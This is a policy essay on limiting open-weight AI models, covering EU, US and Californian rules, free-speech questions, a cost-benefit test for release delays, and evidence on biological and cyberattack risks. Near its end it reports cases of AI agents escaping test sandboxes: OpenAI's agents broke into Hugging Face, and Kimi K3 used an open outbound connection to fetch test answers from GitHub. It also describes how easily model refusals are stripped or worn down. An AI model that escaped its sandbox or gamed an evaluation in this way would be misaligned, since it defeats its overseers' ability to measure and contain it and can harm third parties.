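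By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to continue up the "full escalation ladder" if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. He reports further questions to the companies but no order to restrict or recall a model. The Commission's first targets included companies that host their models and could obey such an order, so even a successful recall of one of their models would be little evidence that open weights can be recalled.

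### NTIA's decision to monitor

In 2024 NTIA's *Policy Approaches* outlined three options for the US government on models with widely available weights. The government could restrict the weights of certain kinds of models, for example through export controls or mandatory staged release. It could monitor the risks and build up the ability to respond. Or it could accept openness and perhaps promote it, through subsidies or government purchases.

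Each option had drawbacks. Restrictions would make models harder to study, might drive researchers and investment abroad, and would do little if other countries kept publishing similar models. Monitoring would be expensive for the government and a burden on small companies. Promoting openness could increase the risks and leave the government less able to understand them.

In its *Recommendations*, NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, but also too little to rule them out for the future. It wanted the government to prepare by choosing measurable warning signs, a threshold and possible responses for each risk. If a closed model became good at designing pathogens, for example, an open model might soon follow, so NTIA recommended testing closed models partly to give officials advance warning. It called the time between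 the closed model and the open one the "policymaking runway".

The agency also recommended criteria for which models should undergo tests before their weights become widely available, with the results made public where possible. It did not want the criteria to depend on size alone. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had beaten the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks, but only Llama 2 was large enough to meet the official definition of a dual-use foundation model.

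This was a reasonable plan for a government that did not yet know how dangerous open models would become, but it left the hardest part undone. NTIA did not set the thresholds, and it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It also recognised that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model, so officials have to notice the warning, agree that the threshold has been reached and impose a rule before then. If they start designing the rule only when the warning comes, they may well be too late.

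### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of such a model. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

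Open-source developers had feared that the shutdown duty would make them responsible for switching off other people's copies, which would in effect have banned open release. The final bill avoided this by defining a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights would have had to be able to shut down the model on its own servers, but not on other people's computers.

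This made the duty possible to obey, but it also meant the shutdown would have protected the public least where a model was most widely available. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would have mattered more for open weights. It covered the danger from modified versions as well as the original, so a developer would have had to consider what other people could do with the weights before publishing them. SB 1047 was therefore a conditional restriction. The developer would have decided whether it had met the condition, and the state's attorney general could have challenged that decision in court.

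Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The small biology model is the kind of case he had in mind. His argument is a reason to add a rule for specialised models, but it doesn't justify leaving the large ones without one.

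### Export controls

The United States introduced its first export control on model weights in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to send advanced chips and certain model weights abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security limited the control on weights to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) likewise describes it as covering the most advanced closed-weight models, and published weights were exempt.

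The rule was designed to keep secret weights from leaving the country without permission. It did not stop a developer from publishing its weights for everyone, including foreigners, and publication could even have exempted the model from the rule. This is strange if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign rivals, but it follows a long-standing principle of American export law, which generally does not restrict published information.

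Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports. The formal rescission took another eighteen months. The bureau issued the replacement on 15 November 2026, to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates the rule to 19 November, possibly the day of publication.

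The new rule controls computing power by requiring suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use the chips to give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to large amounts of computing. The threshold is 12 million units on the bureau's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.

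That is enough for serious training, but far more than anyone needs to run an open-weight model. The compressed 2-trillion-parameter model described earlier would fit on 13 processors with 80 GB each. A Chinese company could therefore download such a model and run it on rented chips in a third country, unless the data centre's Chinese customers together exceeded the threshold. The rule may slow the training of new models abroad, but it does little to control existing ones.

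WilmerHale points out that the bill on remote access had still not become law, so the bureau's authority for the new rule is unclear. The legal authority for the letter that shut down Fable 5 in June was also unclear. A company with enough at stake may eventually ask a court to decide.

### The 2026 testing framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relied on voluntary cooperation. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the order as asking companies to help measure their models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to provide access to the models up to 30 days before wider release. The White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss the framework for these reviews.

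Press reports that month described the framework as exempting open-weight models, but differed on which models were exempt and for how long. MacCarthy, who favours banning open models that fail a government test, objected to leaving them out of the review.

He is right that an early test is more useful for an open-weight model, since nobody can fix the copies after release. Thirty days would be enough for government specialists to remove the model's refusals and try further training, but not to learn how the public would use it.

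The exemption may have made less difference than it seems, because the review is voluntary and developers can release covered models without it. Many leading open-weight models also come from Chinese companies that might not have given the US government early access anyway. But American developers could probably have been persuaded to take part before publishing their weights, and the exemption removed some of the pressure on them.

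### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product containing one. It must offer the system to others through a hosted or similar service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt.

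Such a company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut it down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities and moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", and its measures closely resemble those that O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommended in 2023.

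#### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu's office, in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred, which means one of the following:

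- someone or something has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system has done something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage;
- the system has concealed an ability, intention or action from those monitoring it;
- the system has escaped control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend.

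A dangerous capability would not by itself justify an order. The discovery that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed would probably not have been enough, since nobody reported any of these incidents. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". Lieu cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass the bill, but OpenAI's agents began that attack during a test. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents reached another company's servers, but Congress would do better to settle the point in the bill's text.

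A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

#### How it treats open weights

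Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because people can change them however they want after release. He called this "a difficult problem" and left open the possibility of including such models in an alert system later.

The text mostly supports him. A developer that only posts weights for download does not seem to offer a hosted service or anything similar. But the conditions apply equally to open and closed models, so a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting somebody else's open-weight model would apparently have to be able to shut down its own service. That requirement would be sensible, since the company could meet it and it would not affect anyone running the model at home.

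The bill would also require the Secretary to update the definitions every year, considering among other things how developers make their weights available. A later rule might therefore try to cover open releases. But the bill requires developers to be able to stop a system and cut off its users. No developer could do this for downloaded copies, so a rule that applied the duty to them would amount to a ban on publication. If the rule covered only copies under the developer's control, as SB 1047 did, downloaded copies could keep running.

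The bill, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is not yet law. Two weeks after its introduction, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it before the end of the year. If Congress does not pass it before the present session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Whether weights are protected speech

Any American law that blocked the publication of weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Several organisations raised this issue in comments to NTIA. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and argued that people who publish weights are communicating information. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pointed out that courts had treated source code as expressive and thought a similar argument could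 apply to weights.

The main precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before he could publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no adequate protection against delay or error. The court also stressed that not all software is expressive. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

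Rozenshtein, who later wrote about the Fable 5 order, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Weights are less like speech than Bernstein's program was, because a programmer can read source code and see how it works, but nobody can read billions of numbers and understand what the model will do. People download weights mainly to run the model. But researchers also study them to learn how models represent ideas, and publishing them is part of how scientists share their work.

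A court might therefore protect the publication of weights in some cases without giving developers an absolute right to it. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that the code of a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs was speech. It still upheld a ban on distributing the program, because the ban targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed. The government could make a similar argument for limiting models that carry out cyberattacks. It would have more trouble defending a limit on models that explain how to make a pathogen, because that limit would depend on the information the models give people.

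#### What a licensing scheme would need

Courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor also had to prove that the film was unprotected, and the court had to decide quickly. The Supreme Court has since been less demanding about permits that have nothing to do with content, such as those for events in parks, but it still expects clear standards and effective judicial review.

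A licensing scheme for weights would be safest if it met the stricter test. To meet it, the law would have to define the dangerous capabilities precisely, set a deadline for the decision, require written reasons and let the developer go to court quickly. The confidential letter Anthropic received would be a poor example to follow, because it left the company to guess at the details of the concern.

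The hardest question is what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, silence counts as a refusal to reconsider. That may be tolerable for a hosted service, which can reopen the following week, but if the same rule applied to publication, officials could block a model by doing nothing. If silence counted as approval, an overworked agency might allow the irreversible release of a dangerous model. The law could avoid both results by requiring the agency to ask a judge for a short extension before the deadline and present some evidence of danger.

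The First Amendment also bears on who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Buytaert's proposal would be fairly easy to defend, because it puts the burden of proof on the government. Barrett's would be harder to defend if the government made it compulsory, because the wait would have no fixed end.

A waiting period for models that have passed every test would be even harder to justify, because the government would have no evidence against any particular model. It would have to rely on the general argument that some dangers appear only with use. A court that accepted this argument would probably still want the period to be short, the same for every model above a published threshold, and no longer than the government could show to be useful.

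## How much waiting is worth when similar models are available

A government that makes developers wait before publishing weights has to decide how long a wait is justified. Economists worked out part of the answer in the 1970s, when they studied whether to develop wilderness that nobody could later restore. Their reasoning supports waiting, but it has to be adjusted for AI because others can publish similar models while one developer waits.

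### Why irreversible choices favour waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, compared developing a natural area with preserving it. An owner who waits to dam a valley keeps the choice open, because the valley cannot be restored once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher showed that waiting therefore has a value of its own whenever the owner may learn more about what the valley is worth, even if the owner cares only about the average result.

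Suppose, with invented figures, that a dam would bring in 100, and that the untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 40 or 140 with equal probability, an average of 90. An owner who had to make a permanent choice today would build the dam. But if a year's survey would reveal the valley's value, the owner could wait, then build if it is 40 and preserve the valley if it is 140, for an average of 120. Even if the delay costs 5, waiting brings an average of 115, compared with 100 from building now.

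Economists call the gain from learning "quasi-option value". Here it is 20, the difference between 120 and 100. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes it from a later measure of the net value of waiting, used for business investments. In this example the net value is 15, which is the figure the owner needs to decide whether to wait.

An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Publishing weights clearly meets the first two. The third is more doubtful, because a hosted trial shows little about what people will do with copies they can alter in private. Waiting without learning has no such value, just as a survey that could not show whether a valley was worth 40 or 140 would cost the owner 5 and bring no benefit.

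The valley also has a single owner, so if the owner decides not to build, there is no dam. But a developer that withholds a dangerous model may find that somebody else has published one just like it, in which case the developer has given up the benefits without preventing the harm.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of an open model as the risk it adds beyond closed models and existing technology, such as web search. To estimate it for phishing, for example, a researcher would specify who might send the messages and how, then find out how much phishing already happens and how well email filters and browsers stop it. The researcher would then assess what the open model adds, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

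NTIA also used marginal risk as its standard. It wanted the government to consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

The main objection is that small additions can accumulate, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model. After ten releases, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed (1.1^10), even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model made only a small difference.

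A regulator could catch this by also comparing each model with what was available at some fixed date. But blocking the tenth model alone would be no more useful, since the first nine would still be in circulation. The objection supports a rule that covers all ten developers much more strongly than it supports asking a single developer to hold back.

### A simple test

The value of waiting and marginal risk can go into one rough calculation. The values below are invented.

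| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the model carries a danger its tests missed | 2% |
| *d* | Chance that the period of restricted access reveals the danger | 50% |
| *H* | Harm if the developer publishes the dangerous model | 1,000 |
| *s* | Share of that harm that would happen anyway through other open-weight models | Varies |
| *B* | Benefit lost for each month of waiting | 1 |
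| *T* | Months of waiting | 4 |

Waiting pays when

*p* × *d* × (1 − *s*) × *H* > *B* × *T*

Out of 100 such models, two are dangerous, and waiting reveals one of them. Keeping that model private prevents a harm of 1,000, minus the share *s* that other models would have caused anyway. The expected gain per model is therefore 10 × (1 − *s*), and the loss from waiting is 4. The gain equals the loss when *s* is 60%.

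The value of *s* depends on how soon an equivalent open model appears. Suppose the harm would be spread evenly over the 24 months after publication. If a substitute arrives after four months, it causes the remaining 20 months of harm, so *s* is 20/24, or about 83%.

| Equivalent open model arrives after | *s* | Gain from waiting | Cost | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96% | 0.4 | 4 | No |
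| 4 months | 83% | 1.7 | 4 | No |
| 9.6 months | 60% | 4 | 4 | Break-even |
| 12 months | 50% | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| More than 24 months | 0% | 10 | 4 | Yes |

These results are very sensitive to the harm, *H*. If *H* were 10,000 instead of 1,000, waiting would be worthwhile even if a substitute were only a month away. People worried about pandemics and people worried about spam can therefore agree on every other number and still disagree about whether to wait.

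### What the test leaves out

The test uses a single value for *d*, although a longer wait is more likely to reveal a hidden danger. If the chance of finding a danger that is still hidden is the same each month, a 50% chance over four months means about 16% a month. With *s* at 50%, the first month of waiting is worth 1.6, the second 1.3, the third 1.1 and the fourth 0.95, against a loss of 1 for each month. The developer would therefore do best to stop waiting after three months.

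Waiting can also help when it reveals nothing, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems. Suppose that better defences will end the harm 24 months from now whatever the developer does. A four-month delay then removes a sixth of the harm even if nobody notices the danger. With a substitute four months away, this raises the gain from 1.7 to 3.3, which is still less than the cost of 4. With a substitute twelve months away, the gain rises from 5 to 6.7.

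False alarms make waiting less worthwhile. Most models in the example are harmless, and if the trial wrongly rejects 10% of those, honest users go without them until a substitute arrives. With a substitute twelve months away, that is eight months longer than the planned four. This raises the expected cost from 4 to almost 5, which nearly cancels the gain of 5 in the table.

When similar models are available, waiting prevents less harm but also sacrifices less benefit. A laboratory that can already download an equivalent model loses little by waiting for another, so *B* should fall as *s* rises. When *s* is close to 100%, neither delaying the model nor releasing it has much effect.

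The test also treats a 2% chance of a harm of 1,000 as no worse than a 20% chance of a harm of 100. Many people would give up more to avoid the larger harm, particularly if it meant mass deaths.

Nobody can measure *p*, since it concerns dangers that the tests missed. A regulator can still use the other numbers to work out when waiting would be worthwhile. If a substitute is four months away, a four-month wait would be worthwhile only if *p* × *d* × *H* exceeded 24, and the regulator could ask whether anyone has made a plausible case for a figure that high.

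### How far open models are behind

*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Both figures come from an index that combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI based the May figure on the leading models since January 2026, when the gap averaged 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The earlier gap was around 7 points.

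Individual scores are less certain than the averages suggest. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 (uncertainty range 148.4 to 159.3). GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2 (155.4 to 165.8). A general score also shows little about any particular danger. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

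#### Lags in cyberattack skills

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyberattacks. It puts recent open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

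The upper figure comes from longer attacks on simulated company networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test models on than short tasks. The networks also had no staff defending them. A model that got stuck may have lacked hacking skill or just been bad at following a long plan.

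AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also warns against using the result to predict how soon open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An open model that arrives late but costs much less could cause more harm than the closed model it matches. One long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

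*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) finds that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's own cyberattack index, performs as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

#### The latest general measurement

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another general index to find when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. Several leading open models were two to six months behind when their weights came out, including DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Kimi K3 (95 days).

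The lag keeps growing until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by that date.

A model can match another's test score and still be less useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If so, the 130-day figure understated the practical gap in early 2025.

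| Measurement | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |

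#### The lead over the next open model

These figures can't be used directly in the test because they measure how far open models are behind closed ones, while *s* depends on how soon another open model will match the one a developer is considering publishing. The two are the same only for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic that is considering publishing its best model. Most open-weight developers are already behind the frontier, and their nearest rivals may be only weeks from matching them.

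Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published tests of the hosted version in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of writing working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It also completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Eleven days was therefore long enough to learn that Kimi K3 was more dangerous than the best open model, though still well behind the strongest American models.

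But on 28 August Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 on ExploitBench by the company's own figures. If that score is comparable, withholding Kimi K3 would have delayed public access to this level of skill at writing attacks by only about a month. With the invented numbers, a one-month lead makes *s* 96% and the gain from a four-month wait 0.4, a tenth of the loss from waiting. GLM-5.3 was still the leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index seven weeks after its release, so withholding it might have achieved more.

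Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, almost four weeks after Moonshot published the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro. Delaying Ergo could still have been useful, because Moonshot had reduced its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a model with a lower general score could therefore be more dangerous. A regulator would have to estimate *s* separately for each danger.

### The policymaking runway

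How far open models lag behind closed ones also determines the length of the "policymaking runway", the time officials have to act before an open model gains a dangerous ability. NTIA wanted the government to keep measuring this lag and to track the weaknesses that remain in open models. Measuring is useful because the lag can differ by task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but almost seven months behind on long attacks, so officials worried mainly about long attacks would have had more time than the short-task results suggested.

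Even seven months is a short time to make law, so officials would need thresholds and responses ready in advance, as NTIA recommended. They can gain some time by testing closed models before release. Raschka counted only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, a government that saw those private models would have more time to prepare than his figures imply.

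The runway is also useful even if weights are not restricted. AISI calls it "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

### How matching rules abroad would change the result

A national rule does not restrict substitutes from other countries. NTIA recognised that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights would depend in significant part on other governments agreeing to similar ones. Without such agreement, developers in each country can argue, perhaps correctly, that waiting is useless because developers elsewhere can release similar models.

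Suppose a developer in the home country is considering a four-month wait. A company in country A will publish an equivalent model in four months, and one in country B will do so in twelve. If only the home country has a rule, *s* is 83% and waiting is not worthwhile. If country A also makes its company keep the dangerous model private, the next substitute is twelve months away, *s* falls to 50%, and waiting is worthwhile. If country A only delays publication by four months, *s* is 67% and the gain is 3.3, still below the cost of 4. In this example, waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the foreign rule can block a dangerous model rather than briefly delay it.

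China's draft export rules might do this, since officials could block exports of the most capable weights. According to Shivam, the commerce ministry has said the restrictions would not cover access through websites and apps, so the rules would mainly affect the weights. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing. If officials approve these exports without examining the model, *s* will hardly change.

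Since 16 October 2026 Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration gives the government information about planned exports but does not by itself block them. What counts as exporting an AI model is also less clear than what counts as exporting a metal ingot.

Some companies have become more cautious before the rules are final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent, like Moonshot, reduced its new model's ability to carry out attacks. If these changes last, and users cannot restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning, *s* will fall for cyberattacks and waiting will become more worthwhile elsewhere.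 But unless the final rules require this caution, any of the three companies could abandon it with its next release.

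## Whether the limits protect public safety

The harms people fear from open-weight models differ widely. Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with a model's help, but offenders have been making child abuse images with downloaded models for years. A limit on weights protects the public from a harm only if open models make that harm worse and a delay or recall would reduce it.

### Biological weapons

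The most direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the practical work of making a virus. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

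Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI having greatly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, more than three times as many as this trial had.

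The results showed some signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they took about six days less on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

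#### What has changed since the trial

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make many beginners competent at virology, but those models are now old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matches GPT-5.2 in general ability. GPT-5.2 is a hosted model released in December 2025, four months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

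Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists get more from a model because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This suggests that some of the people who attempt such research already have training, though it does not show that Claude would have determined whether they succeeded.

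Anthropic would not have noticed if those scientists had used a downloaded model instead. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found several open-weight models "quite comparable" in ability to frontier models. She also says that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though it did not check whether the answers were correct.

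Guerra points out that even with a correct answer, an attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The trial supplied a working laboratory and the materials, so it left out some of the hardest parts.

There is little evidence that terrorists use these models. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a plotter might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that open and closed models scored similarly overall, but that every model whose refusals had been removed failed. The score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. Yet apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence of terrorists or extremists using the models. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*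 also treats such an attack as a future event.

#### Whether a delay or a recall would help

A waiting period could be especially useful in biology, because a laboratory trial takes about as long as a reasonable wait. Participants in the 2025 trial worked for eight weeks. A developer could run a larger trial on its hosted model, with the refusals removed, to measure how much practical help the model gives, which a written exam on launch day can't do. It could then publish the weights only if the model gave little help.

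Recalling a hosted model would also be useful, because the work is slow. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If someone making a weapon needs help over a similar period, an operator that notices can end his access before he finishes, but not if he has a copy of the weights.

The danger itself remains unproven, so the case for a limit rests on how much harm a pandemic would do.

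### Cyberattacks

Researchers can test a model's hacking more realistically than its weapon-making, because they can build a network and let the model attack it. In government tests in 2026, the best open-weight models could carry out substantial parts of an attack on their own, but were less capable than the best hosted models.

On the 32-step network attack described earlier, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, which is a month newer, reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had been given a way in. But in 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so in 20 of them on average.

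AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in October tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

Some commercial tests show open models closer to the best models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports results from Vals, a company that evaluates AI. A DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals in two simulated break-ins, compared with 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery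 New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was better at finding planted flaws than five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI in a test by the security firm A Security. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and the test included no Anthropic models.

#### What open weights add for an attacker

These comparisons may understate how much open weights help criminals. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but a criminal using an ordinary account would face those safeguards. Kimi K3 attempted all of the attacks despite its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that simply asked it to develop an exploit. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, repeating the request a few times got it to comply. An open model six months behind may therefore be the most capable hacking tool that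 many criminals can use.

Limits on open-weight models would not have stopped the best-documented AI attack of the year, because the attacking models were not open-weight. By OpenAI's account, agents it was testing in July got onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

#### The escape of Kimi K3

In early August, news spread that Kimi K3 had also escaped from a test. Frontier Security, an American research firm, was measuring the model's defensive skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* explains that the firm had blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones. Kimi K3 found this gap, accessed GitHub and used the test solutions published there.

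Accounts differ on whose testing environment Kimi K3 escaped. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, attributes it to AISI, and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) calls it a British government sandbox. Business Standard says Frontier Security ran the test on AISI's benchmark software, which probably explains the confusion.

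Kimi K3 used access that had been left open to look up the answers, and it attacked nobody, so "escape" makes the episode sound worse than it was. Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, called it "specification gaming", which means achieving a task's stated goal in a way its designers did not intend. The episode is weak evidence of hacking skill, but it does suggest that the model will ignore the purpose of a restriction that gets in its way.

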